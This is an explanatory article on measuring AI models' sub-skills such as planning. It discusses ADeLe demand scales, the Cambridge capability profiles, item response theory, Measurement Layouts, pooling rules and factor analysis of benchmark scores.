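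An average r_WG of 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of roughly nine-tenths of a level between GPT-4o and the human consensus. It doesn't mean that they chose the same level 86% of the time, since the formula would give about 0.83 even if GPT-4o had always been exactly one level away. Two of the human raters typically differed from each other by about one level. This doesn't make GPT-4o the better annotator, because it was compared with a consensus from which discussion had already removed some individual mistakes.

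The first version of the study calls the 0.86 an r_WG in one place and a Spearman correlation in another. The *Nature* version calls it an r_WG, so it is best treated as one. The two measures can differ greatly. A Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two raters rank the items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If one rater always scores one level higher than the other, their Spearman correlation is still 1. If two raters each toss a coin to choose between levels 1 and 2, their Spearman correlation is about zero, but their r_WG is about 0.91 because their ratings never differ by more than one level.

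Agreement also varies by scale. The five people agreed least about knowledge of the social sciences and humanities (0.70) and of applied sciences and professions (0.73). GPT-4o was closest to the consensus on natural sciences and verbal expression (both 0.94) and furthest from it on applied sciences (0.75). On the verbal expression scale, a multiple-choice question normally counts as level 1 however complicated its options are, which settles many cases. Raters have no similarly simple rule for deciding whether a legal question needs undergraduate or graduate knowledge.

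### The missing planning scale

ADeLe has no scale for planning or tool use. Its first version covers only text, and its benchmarks consist mostly of questions to answer rather than tools to operate. The absence of planning is more surprising, because ADeLe descends from Tolan's list of 14 abilities, which includes planning. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven that they considered applicable to language models, and planning is not among them. They give auditory processing as an example of an ability they discarded.

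ADeLe can still label planning problems, and it rates the Blocksworld puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking* on logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, volume and other scales. These labels can show that a planning item requires long chains of deduction or takes an hour, but not that it requires more replanning than another item. They also cannot distinguish an agent that loses track of its goal from one that reasons badly. ADeLe suits the single-answer questions it was built on better than the office agents' work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions for agents could add scales.

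### Two models and 18 capabilities

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, adapted the method to workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They describe a different set of 18 capabilities, drawn from research on human cognition, which cover memory, executive control, objects and space, and social communication. The rubrics again run from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5.

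The team built a set of 19,576 items from 22 existing benchmarks, including 2,000 items from PlanBench. To choose how many items to take from each benchmark, they had GPT-4o label a random sample of 200 items from each. They aimed for a mix that mostly followed the levels in these samples but included extra items at rare, high levels. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the whole set.

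Prunty and colleagues measured agreement between GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings with a rank correlation and a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They dropped any capability that scored below 0.30 on both measures. This removed two, attention and inhibitory control (staying focused and resisting distractions) and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Their rank correlations were 0.09 or lower, so GPT-4o's ratings on them barely predicted Gemini's. The other 16 had correlations between 0.38 and 0.81, and the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items.

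ADeLe also has an attention scale, on which five people scored 0.91 and GPT-4o 0.86. The contrast between the two studies could come from their different definitions of attention, items or annotators, or from the choice of index, as the example of the coin-tossing raters shows. A rank correlation would make ADeLe's attention figures easier to trust.

Items also tended to demand many of the 16 remaining capabilities together. If every item that needs a lot of planning also needs a lot of working memory, you can't tell from a model's right and wrong answers which one it lacks. Prunty's team grouped capabilities whose labels rose and fell together, and averaged the levels in each group to form a single dimension. The eight resulting dimensions were: information integration and control, language, semantic memory (general knowledge), action planning and simulation, instrumental reasoning, episodic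 memory (memory for events), social cognition, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

The merging reflects the test items, not the systems that answer them. Prunty and colleagues say that two capabilities can be conceptually distinct and still occur together. The same procedure could produce different groups with a different mix of benchmarks.

ADeLe kept all 18 of its scales despite similar overlaps. Two of the correlations between scales exceed 0.8, and both involve the conceptualisation, learning and abstraction scale. Zhou and colleagues would call two scales redundant only if nobody could write an item that was high on one and low on the other. That test is sensible for someone designing new items, but the Cambridge approach is more cautious for someone limited to existing items, because it reports separate scores only when the evidence can distinguish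 them.

The Cambridge labels also show why it matters how much of a sub-skill an item needs. Every item in the final set needs some language, so a yes-or-no label for language would be the same for all of them. Even the graded labels barely vary, with 15% at level 1, 82% at level 2 and 3% at level 3. Planning varies more. About 94% of the items involve some action planning, and of these 54% are at level 1, 35% at level 2 and 11% at level 3. The share at levels 4 and 5 rounds to zero, so a strong planner could pass nearly every item without showing the limit of its ability.

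### Can models label tests for models?

Both studies use language models to label items that language models are then tested on, so an annotator's own weaknesses could influence its labels. If GPT-4o gave high levels to the items it found confusing, its failures on them would look like normal failures on hard items, and its ability profile would overstate its abilities.

Prunty and colleagues reply that the annotator and the system under test have different roles, because the annotator only applies a rubric that contains the judgement of human experts. They add that earlier research has established that models can do this kind of work reliably. The reply deals well with the worry that models set the standard, but it is less convincing on whether they can apply it correctly, because deciding what an item requires often means understanding how to solve it. An annotator that doesn't know how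 to approach the 2,019-corner polygon can't easily tell that it takes a long chain of deductions.

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues correlated how far GPT-4o's labels departed from the human consensus with whether it got the items wrong. The correlations averaged −0.06, and the team concluded that there was little or no link. But individual correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.28 roughly one time in 20, so about one of the 18 scales should be that far from zero. In fact five scales are, three with negative correlations and two with positive ones. The data rule out a strong bias in one direction across all the scales, but not smaller distortions on particular ones.

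More reassuringly, the team found no case among the 900 checked by humans in which GPT-4o rated an item's main demand two or more levels below the consensus, so it did not make hard items look easy. Other models also gave similar labels. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.83 against the human consensus, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.74, although it scored only 0.54 on formal sciences. Evaluators can now relabel the items with stronger models at modest cost.

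Besides labelling, ADeLe prompts language models to judge whether an item's official answer is accurate and whether the question is clear, and to mark the answers of the systems under test. Agreement between models and people about demand levels does not measure errors in those steps.

The Cambridge study used models from two companies as annotators, which protects against the biases of any one model. GPT-4o gave higher levels for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini gave higher levels for semantic memory. Averaging the two sets of labels evens out these differences, but it cannot show which model was more accurate or reveal mistakes that both models make. To find shared mistakes, the team would need people to label some of the same items.

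## How do right and wrong answers become a score for each sub-skill?

Once every item in a test has sub-skill labels, an evaluator can give the test to an AI model and record which items it gets right. The usual score for a sub-skill such as planning is the percentage of items labelled "planning" that the model got right. This is easy to calculate, but it misleads when items differ in difficulty or need several skills at once.

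### What goes wrong with averages

A model's average score depends on how hard the chosen items are. Zhou and colleagues, who built the ADeLe scales, illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. It correctly answered 62% of 3,785 items that mainly require knowledge of the natural sciences. Repeating the 699 hardest of these items 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, although its knowledge of science would be unchanged. For the same reason, a model that scores 70% on one set of logic benchmarks may be no better at logic than one that scores 50% on another set.

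Items that need several skills distort the average in a different way. Agent A, the imaginary office assistant that picks the wrong tools, looked mediocre at following changed plans only because some of those requests also required a choice between tools. Labels overlap much more in real benchmarks. In the test set that Prunty and colleagues built, every item needs some language, so a system's average for "language" is its average for the whole test. On average, the six AI systems they tested got between 56% and 59% of the items right for six of the eight dimensions, including planning and general knowledge, so readers can learn almost nothing from those figures about what the systems are good at.

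### Item response theory

Educational testers have to deal with differences in difficulty whenever two pupils sit different exams. Their standard solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is at the same time. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and about 27% if it is one unit below.

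Suppose one AI model gets 73% on items of difficulty 0 and another gets 50% on items of difficulty 2. The first has an ability of 1 and the second an ability of 2, so the model with the lower score is more able. This comparison is valid only if both sets of items are on the same difficulty scale, which requires some overlap, such as other models that have taken both sets.

The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by each item's discrimination, a number that is high for items that sharply separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success, to allow for guessing. On a four-option question with a 25% minimum, a model with a 27% chance of working out the answer would be right about 45% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27).

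The estimates are less stable for AI models than for people. Testers infer an item's difficulty from who gets it right, and the mix of abilities changes slowly among adults but every few months among AI models. Adding a new generation of models to the data can shift the estimated difficulty of old items and ability of old models. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team raises this objection to Epoch AI's capability index, which applies item response theory to many models and benchmarks. The index also gives each model a single number, so it can't show a model's strengths and weaknesses across sub-skills.

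Standard item response theory cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has attempted. An extension called the linear logistic test model solves this by calculating difficulty from the skills an item requires, but it still gives each test-taker only one ability score.

### ADeLe's ability curves

ADeLe uses demand levels in place of estimated difficulties. The levels come from written rubrics, so they don't depend on which models take the test, and Zhou and colleagues can measure a model's abilities from its own answers alone. Ideally they would have items for every combination of levels, but 18 scales with six levels each would require more than 100 trillion items. Instead they measure one ability at a time:

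1. Keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring.
2. Calculate the percentage of these items that the model gets right at each demand level.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly as demand rises.
4. Read off the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's ability.

In the published supplement's example of the first step, three items need level 2 of "identifying relevant information", but only one, a question about population, counts towards that point on the curve. The other two need a higher level of something else. One of them, about a 58-year-old man, needs level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, so a model that failed it would probably lack enough of that knowledge.

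For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, this step kept 3,785 of the 16,108 items: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5+. The fitted curve crossed 50% at 4.3, which is the model's ability score. This means the model would get about half the items right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5, not that it has mastered everything up to level 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would leave the score at 4.3, because the percentage correct at each level would stay the same and every level with at least 100 items has equal weight in the fit.

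Because the method allows ties, it separates skills less cleanly. An item at level 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves, so a model that knows the science but makes a logical mistake loses credit on both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how demands overlap in their test items and may be less accurate when few items are "pure".

The ability figures are also less certain at the ends of the scale. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the items right, and the strongest models have abilities above 5 on some scales, beyond the highest level in the rubrics. To make the curves come down, the team adds an artificial data point at level 20, where it assumes that every model fails. A strong model's ability figure therefore depends partly on this assumption.

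The exact definition of ability matters for weak models. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the area under the curve, which is almost the same as the 50% point if the curve starts near 100%. Many weak models have curves that start much lower. If a curve starts at 62% at level 0 and crosses 50% at level 1, the area is about 2.0, double the 50% point.

Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, the newest from around the start of 2025. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. The reasoning models were also better at modelling other people's minds, though only about 300 items tested this. The largest Llama model scored only slightly higher than the second largest on nearly every scale.

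Comparing one model's abilities across scales is riskier, since level 4 in natural science and level 4 in logic may not be equally hard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the scales comparable by linking an item's difficulty to the share of the world's population that could answer it correctly. It starts with items that people have already attempted, then uses language models to adjust for how those people differ from the world's population. If *p* is the estimated share who would succeed, the level is −log(*p*). With logarithms to base 10, an item that one person in 100 could solve would be at level 2, whether it tested chemistry or logic.

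### Estimating several abilities together

Each of ADeLe's curves leaves out items on which another demand is higher than the one being measured. An evaluator can instead keep all the items and estimate the abilities together, using a system's results on some items to explain its failures on others. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called Measurement Layouts.

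One example is an agent in a simulated 3D arena that has to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight, remember which wall it is behind, and find its way there. A single failure could come from lacking any of these abilities. But if the same agent does well on tasks with harder navigation, and on others that need a better memory, the most likely explanation for the failure is that it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

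A Measurement Layout expresses this reasoning in equations that link the features of each task to the abilities it needs. Burden and colleagues applied it to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 reward-finding tasks. The chance of reaching the reward depended on the entrant's navigation ability, minus the effects of the reward's distance and whether it lay behind the entrant, with an adjustment for any tendency to favour left or right. The chance of seeing the reward depended on visual ability and the reward's size. The team multiplied the two chances because being able to move doesn't help an agent that can't see. They also allowed for random noise.

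The method then infers an entrant's abilities from its results. It starts with a wide range of possible ability levels and gives more weight to those that would make the entrant's actual pattern of successes and failures likely. This produces a range of plausible values for each ability, which stays wide when the test provides little evidence. The entrants' success rates ran from 4% to 99%. The estimated abilities of the weakest and strongest were at the ends of the scale, but some entrants in between had clearly different levels of navigation and vision.

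Unlike item response theory, this method works with the results of a single system. But someone has to write the equations, and the estimated abilities depend on them.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

The equations must specify what happens when an item draws on two skills and the system has only one. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) distinguishes compensatory statistical models, in which the chance of success is high if either skill is high, from non-compensatory ones, in which both must be high. Recognising a friend fits the compensatory model because a good ear for voices can make up for poor eyesight. Driving is non-compensatory, since, as Prunty and colleagues point out, excellent spatial reasoning won't help someone who has never learned to work the controls.

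*SkillEval* gives an example of each from real AI models. One item, about people trading books, required a model to follow a sequence of events and track who had which object. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, and models with only one solved it 22% to 33% of the time. The other item required a model to keep to a word count and write dialogue in Urdu. *SkillEval* classes it as compensatory because models with either skill alone did better than models with neither, which solved it 12% of the time. But the two skills were far from interchangeable, since models with only the word-count skill solved it 97% of the time and models with only the Urdu skill solved it 42% of the time.

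Prunty and colleagues adapted Measurement Layouts to their eight dimensions and used a formula that can behave in either way. For each dimension that an item needs, they calculate a margin:

m = c − λD

Here c is the system's capability, D is the item's demand level, and λ, fixed at 1, sets how much each extra level of demand matters. A positive margin means the system has more of the capability than the item requires. A pooling rule combines the item's margins into one number, and the formula adds an intercept, α, that applies to every item. The function σ turns the total into a chance of success.

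Suppose a system has a capability of 4 in language and 1 in planning, and an item demands level 2 of each. The margins are 2 and −1. With an intercept of 0, the chance of success depends on the pooling rule:

| Pooling rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average (strengths make up for weaknesses) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | −0.36 | 41% |
| Weakest link only | −1 | 27% |

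The soft minimum is a compromise that gives more weight to low margins without ignoring high ones. Its formula is

combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm))

where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is called the temperature. In the example, e⁻² is 0.14 and e¹ is 2.72. Their average is 1.43, and −ln(1.43) is −0.36. A temperature close to 0 gives nearly the same result as averaging the margins, and a very high one gives nearly the same result as the weakest link.

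The non-compensatory formula that Huang and colleagues describe is stricter than any of these. It multiplies a separate chance of success for each margin, which gives 88% × 27%, or about 24%. The result is below 27% because the system could also fail on language.

### The test on simulated agents

No one knows an AI system's true capability levels, so Prunty and colleagues couldn't check their estimates directly. Instead they created 20 simulated agents, each a list of eight capability levels drawn at random. They used their formula to generate each agent's right and wrong answers on the test set, then tried to recover the original levels from the answers.

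The team used the test to choose a pooling rule. With simple averaging, the dimensions that nearly every item needs were the hardest to recover. The correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.61 for information integration and control, 0.67 for language and 0.73 for semantic memory (general knowledge). With a soft minimum at temperature 1, these rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92, although instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The team chose temperature 1 because it gave the best result for the worst-recovered dimension. The rule that makes capabilities easiest to estimate may not be the one that best describes how AI systems succeed and fail.

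The researchers also had to decide how to set the intercept. The system with capabilities of 4 and 1 and an intercept of 0 has a 41% chance of success on the example item. If its capabilities were 5 and 2 and its intercept were −1, its chance would still be 41%, and its chances on every other item that needs both dimensions would also stay the same. If each agent has its own intercept, it is therefore impossible to tell from an agent's answers whether it is generally capable or has a high intercept.

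| Intercept | Recovery of profile shape (r) | Recovery of overall level (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Shared by all agents | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Fixed at its true value | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Prunty and colleagues recovered an agent's shape (its relative strengths and weaknesses) equally well in every case, but could recover its level (its average capability) only when the agents had a common reference point. They therefore used a shared intercept. As a result, adding or removing an agent can shift every agent's level, which brings back some of the dependence on other test-takers that ADeLe avoids.

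These high correlations show that the method is internally consistent. The same formula generated the answers and interpreted them, so the test could not show whether the formula fits real systems. If real systems made up for weak planning with broad knowledge, for example, the method would still produce a profile with error margins, but the profile could be wrong. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish that their assumptions hold in practice, and leave that to future work.

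Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of combining abilities for their 15 real models. For each of the 18 scales, they turned the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, then averaged these chances together with the chance of guessing correctly. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher chance to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Ranking items at random would score 50%. The ordinary average and the geometric mean, which low values pull down more strongly, both scored about 74%, and a compromise between them scored 76%. Weak abilities may therefore matter more than an ordinary average implies, but a two-point gap is weak evidence for any particular rule.

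The choice between compensatory and non-compensatory models may matter less than the example with two margins suggests. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites earlier research in which the two gave quite similar estimates of skill. It also notes that non-compensatory models need more data and give less precise estimates.

### Six systems from Google and OpenAI

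Prunty and colleagues used the method to profile six real systems, as part of a project to match AI systems to the skills that workers say their jobs need. The table shows the share of all items each system got right and its estimated level on four of the eight dimensions. The standard deviations in brackets show the uncertainty in the planning estimates.

| System | Items correct | Semantic memory | Planning | Instrumental reasoning | Object permanence |
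|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 6.25 | 4.25 (0.34) | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 6.12 | 2.37 (0.15) | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 62% | 6.34 | 1.63 (0.15) | 1.71 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 6.17 | 1.34 (0.14) | 1.30 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 5.73 | 0.03 (0.12) | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 2.95 | 2.31 (0.25) | −0.51 | 1.58 |

Across the six systems, semantic memory averaged 5.59, social cognition 4.08 and language 4.02. Planning averaged 1.99, above only instrumental reasoning (1.22) and object permanence (0.29). Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, since its planning was well above its episodic memory, at 2.67. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the strongest systems stand out much more for planning and control than for knowledge or language.

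Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning is large compared with the standard deviations, but these assume that the demand labels and the soft minimum are correct. On average, the planning estimate also had a correlation of 0.61 with the estimate for whichever other dimension it was most closely correlated with, so a somewhat different planning level, offset by a change in another dimension, would fit a system's answers almost as well.

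It is harder to conclude that these systems are worse at planning than at language, because a level on one scale is not equivalent to the same level on another. Prunty and colleagues also assume that an extra level of demand adds the same difficulty to an item on every dimension. If an extra level of planning adds more difficulty than an extra level of language, the method will record this as a difference in capability. Comparing two systems' planning avoids much of this problem, because the same rubric and items apply to both.

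The real profiles are also far more uneven than the simulated ones. The gap between the strongest and weakest capabilities was about 3 points in the most uneven simulated agent, but between 4.8 and 6.5 points in the real systems. The real systems may have much sharper strengths and weaknesses than the team allowed for, or the formula may fit them poorly, with some of its errors showing up as very high or low capabilities. The simulation can't settle this because it included no profiles this uneven.

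The planning dimension, called action planning and simulation, also covers procedural memory (knowing how to carry out learned tasks), mental simulation, and spatial reasoning and navigation. Its test set has 2,000 PlanBench items and nearly 3,000 from two benchmarks on spatial relations and text-based route finding. A system that loses track of left and right could therefore get a low planning score even if it orders actions sensibly.

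All the items are text, and the systems answered them without tools or external memory. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the test set has too little long-term planning and interactive tool use, and that the right software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. For instance, a program that records where things are could compensate for weak object permanence.

The six systems are also out of date. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, in early 2026. Google has since released Gemini 4, and OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models. All three OpenAI systems were small, cheap versions even at release, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two companies. To add current models, the team would have to refit all the systems together, because the shared intercept makes each one's level depend on the others.

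## How can researchers tell whether a sub-skill is real?

A score for a sub-skill is not evidence that the sub-skill exists. Prunty and colleagues' method gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a planning level of 4.25, but it would have produced a level for almost any label the annotators gave the items. If they had recorded how many animals each item mentions, the same statistics would have given every system an "animal level" with a margin of error.

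Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as extraversion, which nobody can observe directly. They ask about a test's construct validity, or how well it measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

Four kinds of evidence would support a proposed sub-skill. The table shows what each would look like for planning.

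| Evidence | What researchers would find for planning |
|---|---|
| Tests of the skill agree with one another more than with tests of other skills | Models that do well on Blocksworld also do well at planning trips, beyond what their general ability would suggest |
| The items need the skill and little else | Items range from easy plans to hard ones, and models seldom fail them for lack of knowledge |
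| Scores predict results on new items | A planning score from one benchmark helps forecast which items a model will solve on another |
| Changing the skill changes the behaviour | Training a model to plan improves work that needs planning but not, say, translation |

### Do tests of one skill agree with each other?

The simplest check is to test the same skill in two formats. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use with people, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a 3 × 3 grid and supplies the missing cell. They presented 200 text versions of this test in two formats. When models chose from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right and GPT-5 got 54%. When models had to write the answer themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 38.5%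 and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. The grids were the same, so the two models looked about equal at abstract reasoning in one test and 22 points apart in the other only because the format changed.

In another test, a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when also given a text description that added no new information. An evaluator who used only the picture version might have concluded that GPT-5 has poor working memory.

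When researchers have scores for many models on many benchmarks, they can use factor analysis, the technique psychologists used to develop their lists of human abilities. They calculate how closely the scores on each pair of benchmarks rise and fall together across models, then look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce roughly the same correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

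Suppose there are three planning benchmarks and three translation benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.8 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.2 between benchmarks of different kinds, the first principal component accounts for 53% of the variation in scores. The second, which contrasts planning with translation, accounts for 33%. This would be good evidence of two skills. If the correlation is 0.8 between every pair, the first component accounts for 83% and each of the others for about 3%. Dividing the benchmarks into planning and translation would then not help explain the scores.

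Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo, found three, which the team interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), by Ilić and Gignac, found a single general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They argued that it reflects achievement, or what a system has learned, more than intelligence.

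Newer studies also find one large factor, sometimes with a smaller one beside it. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the group's capability index. The first component of those data accounts for about half the variation and gives similar positive weights to science, coding and mathematics benchmarks. The second gives high weights to agent benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

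This second component is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a separate skill for agent work. But it is only borderline significant compared with random data, and it may reflect what Anthropic chose to work on rather than an ability that exists in all models. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which could strengthen existing patterns.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following six months. Among four models released later, after reasoning models had appeared, it accounted for 64%, and a second component accounted for most of the rest. Krakauer sees this as evidence that models are becoming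 more specialised beneath their general ability.

Four models are too few to show this. With only four, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and one unusual model could create a second component. Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Some benchmarks had also become too easy. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

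In the *ADELE technical blog*, Lexin Zhou, the lead author of the ADeLe study, attributes the disagreement about the number of factors mainly to the changing mix of models. New models can change the results of factor analysis, as they can the estimates from item response theory. Still, none of these studies found anything like the Fudan taxonomy's 14 domains or ADeLe's 18 scales. If those finer divisions are real, the evidence for them has to come from something other than correlations between benchmark scores.

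### What a high correlation does and does not show

Epoch AI also compares how benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73. Tests of different mental abilities in people have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. In its summary, the median correlation is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, but its description of the method swaps the two figures. Either way, a benchmark's category does little to predict which other benchmarks will rank models similarly.

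Two benchmarks can be highly correlated without measuring the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Release date has a similar effect on AI models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's Time Horizons, which includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

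Suppose researchers test two models from each of three generations:

| Model | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest, first | 20 | 30 |
| Oldest, second | 30 | 20 |
| Middle, first | 50 | 60 |
| Middle, second | 60 | 50 |
| Newest, first | 80 | 90 |
| Newest, second | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between planning and tool use is 0.92, and one component accounts for 96% of the variation in scores. But within each generation, the better planner is worse at using tools. The two newest models have equal general scores, so a company choosing between them could learn much more from their separate scores for planning and tool use.

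A strong general factor and useful sub-skills can both exist. The factor summarises differences across the whole sample, which are often large because the sample includes old and small models. People choosing between similar models, or trying to fix one, need to know about the differences the factor doesn't explain. Factor analysis also cannot detect a skill that all the models in the sample have or all lack, because it uses only differences between models.

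Kearns argues that the general factor is often a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at most things. He used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores, to fit a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, with measurement error. This removed the general factor and, after adjusting for complexity, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a method that treats capabilities as combinations of scores without measurement error.

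Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because developers fund work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

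Psychologists have a similar argument about people. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarises test results from a general ability that causes them. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. If each test draws on many small mental processes, and different tests share some of them, the scores will be positively correlated even if no single process is used in every test.

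A low correlation can also mislead. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, which tests advanced knowledge, and suggests that the two skills are nearly independent. But the sample is small, and models with nearly perfect coding scores can't be ranked reliably. Prunty and colleagues merged some capabilities because their labels on test items were correlated, but such correlations don't show whether models strong in one skill are strong in another.

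### Do benchmarks need the skill in their name?

A benchmark can fail to measure its stated skill in two ways. It may have too few items at some demand levels to separate strong models from weak ones, or its items may also require other skills. Zhou and colleagues call these a lack of sensitivity and a lack of specificity. They checked 20 benchmarks for both problems using the benchmarks' ADeLe labels.

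Some benchmarks match their names, such as the chemistry and physics-based ChemLLMBench and SciBench, which make high demands on scientific knowledge. But a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability that ADeLe labels, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could fail these questions because it lacks knowledge or because it misses the relevant information in a long passage. The reasoning section of LiveBench has the same problem.

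Zhou and colleagues conclude that three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, have too narrow a range of difficulty to measure improvements in the skill. This conclusion is less secure than the one about the civil service questions, because ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time. Its labels show how much logic, knowledge or attention the items need, but the items could still differ in how much difficult reasoning about dates they require.

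Together, the 20 benchmarks contain few items that require a model to understand other people's thoughts or reason about space. A low score for either ability would therefore be based on little evidence. The ADeLe Team also says in its summary for Microsoft that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning.

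These findings do not cover the main planning and tool-use benchmarks, which are not in ADeLe's collection, but those benchmarks can have similar faults. OpenAI's o1-preview looked bad at checking plans in ACPBench Hard largely because its step numbers were off by one, which is a problem of specificity.

A benchmark that requires many skills may still be useful. Someone hiring for the civil service may want questions that test knowledge, logic and careful reading together, because the job needs all three. But it would be a mistake to report the result as a score for logic alone.

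### Do the labels predict success on new items?

If ADeLe's labels describe what makes an item hard, they should help predict whether a given model will solve an item it has never attempted. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a predictor for each of 15 models on that model's past successes and failures. The predictor was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It received only each item's 18 demand levels and unguessability, not the question itself.

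The researchers compared the demand-based predictor with two predictors that used the wording of the question. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the question's words, produced by a method called GloVe. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the result from the question's text. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted, compared with four seconds on a laptop processor for the demand-based predictor.

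The team tested all three predictors in three ways. In the easiest test, the new items came from the same 63 tasks as the training items. In the next, they withheld entire tasks from training, and in the hardest, entire benchmarks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every item.

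The table shows averages across the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. It also includes predictors that used fewer labels, and one that used only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe labels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful labels | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
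| Only unfamiliarity, length and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
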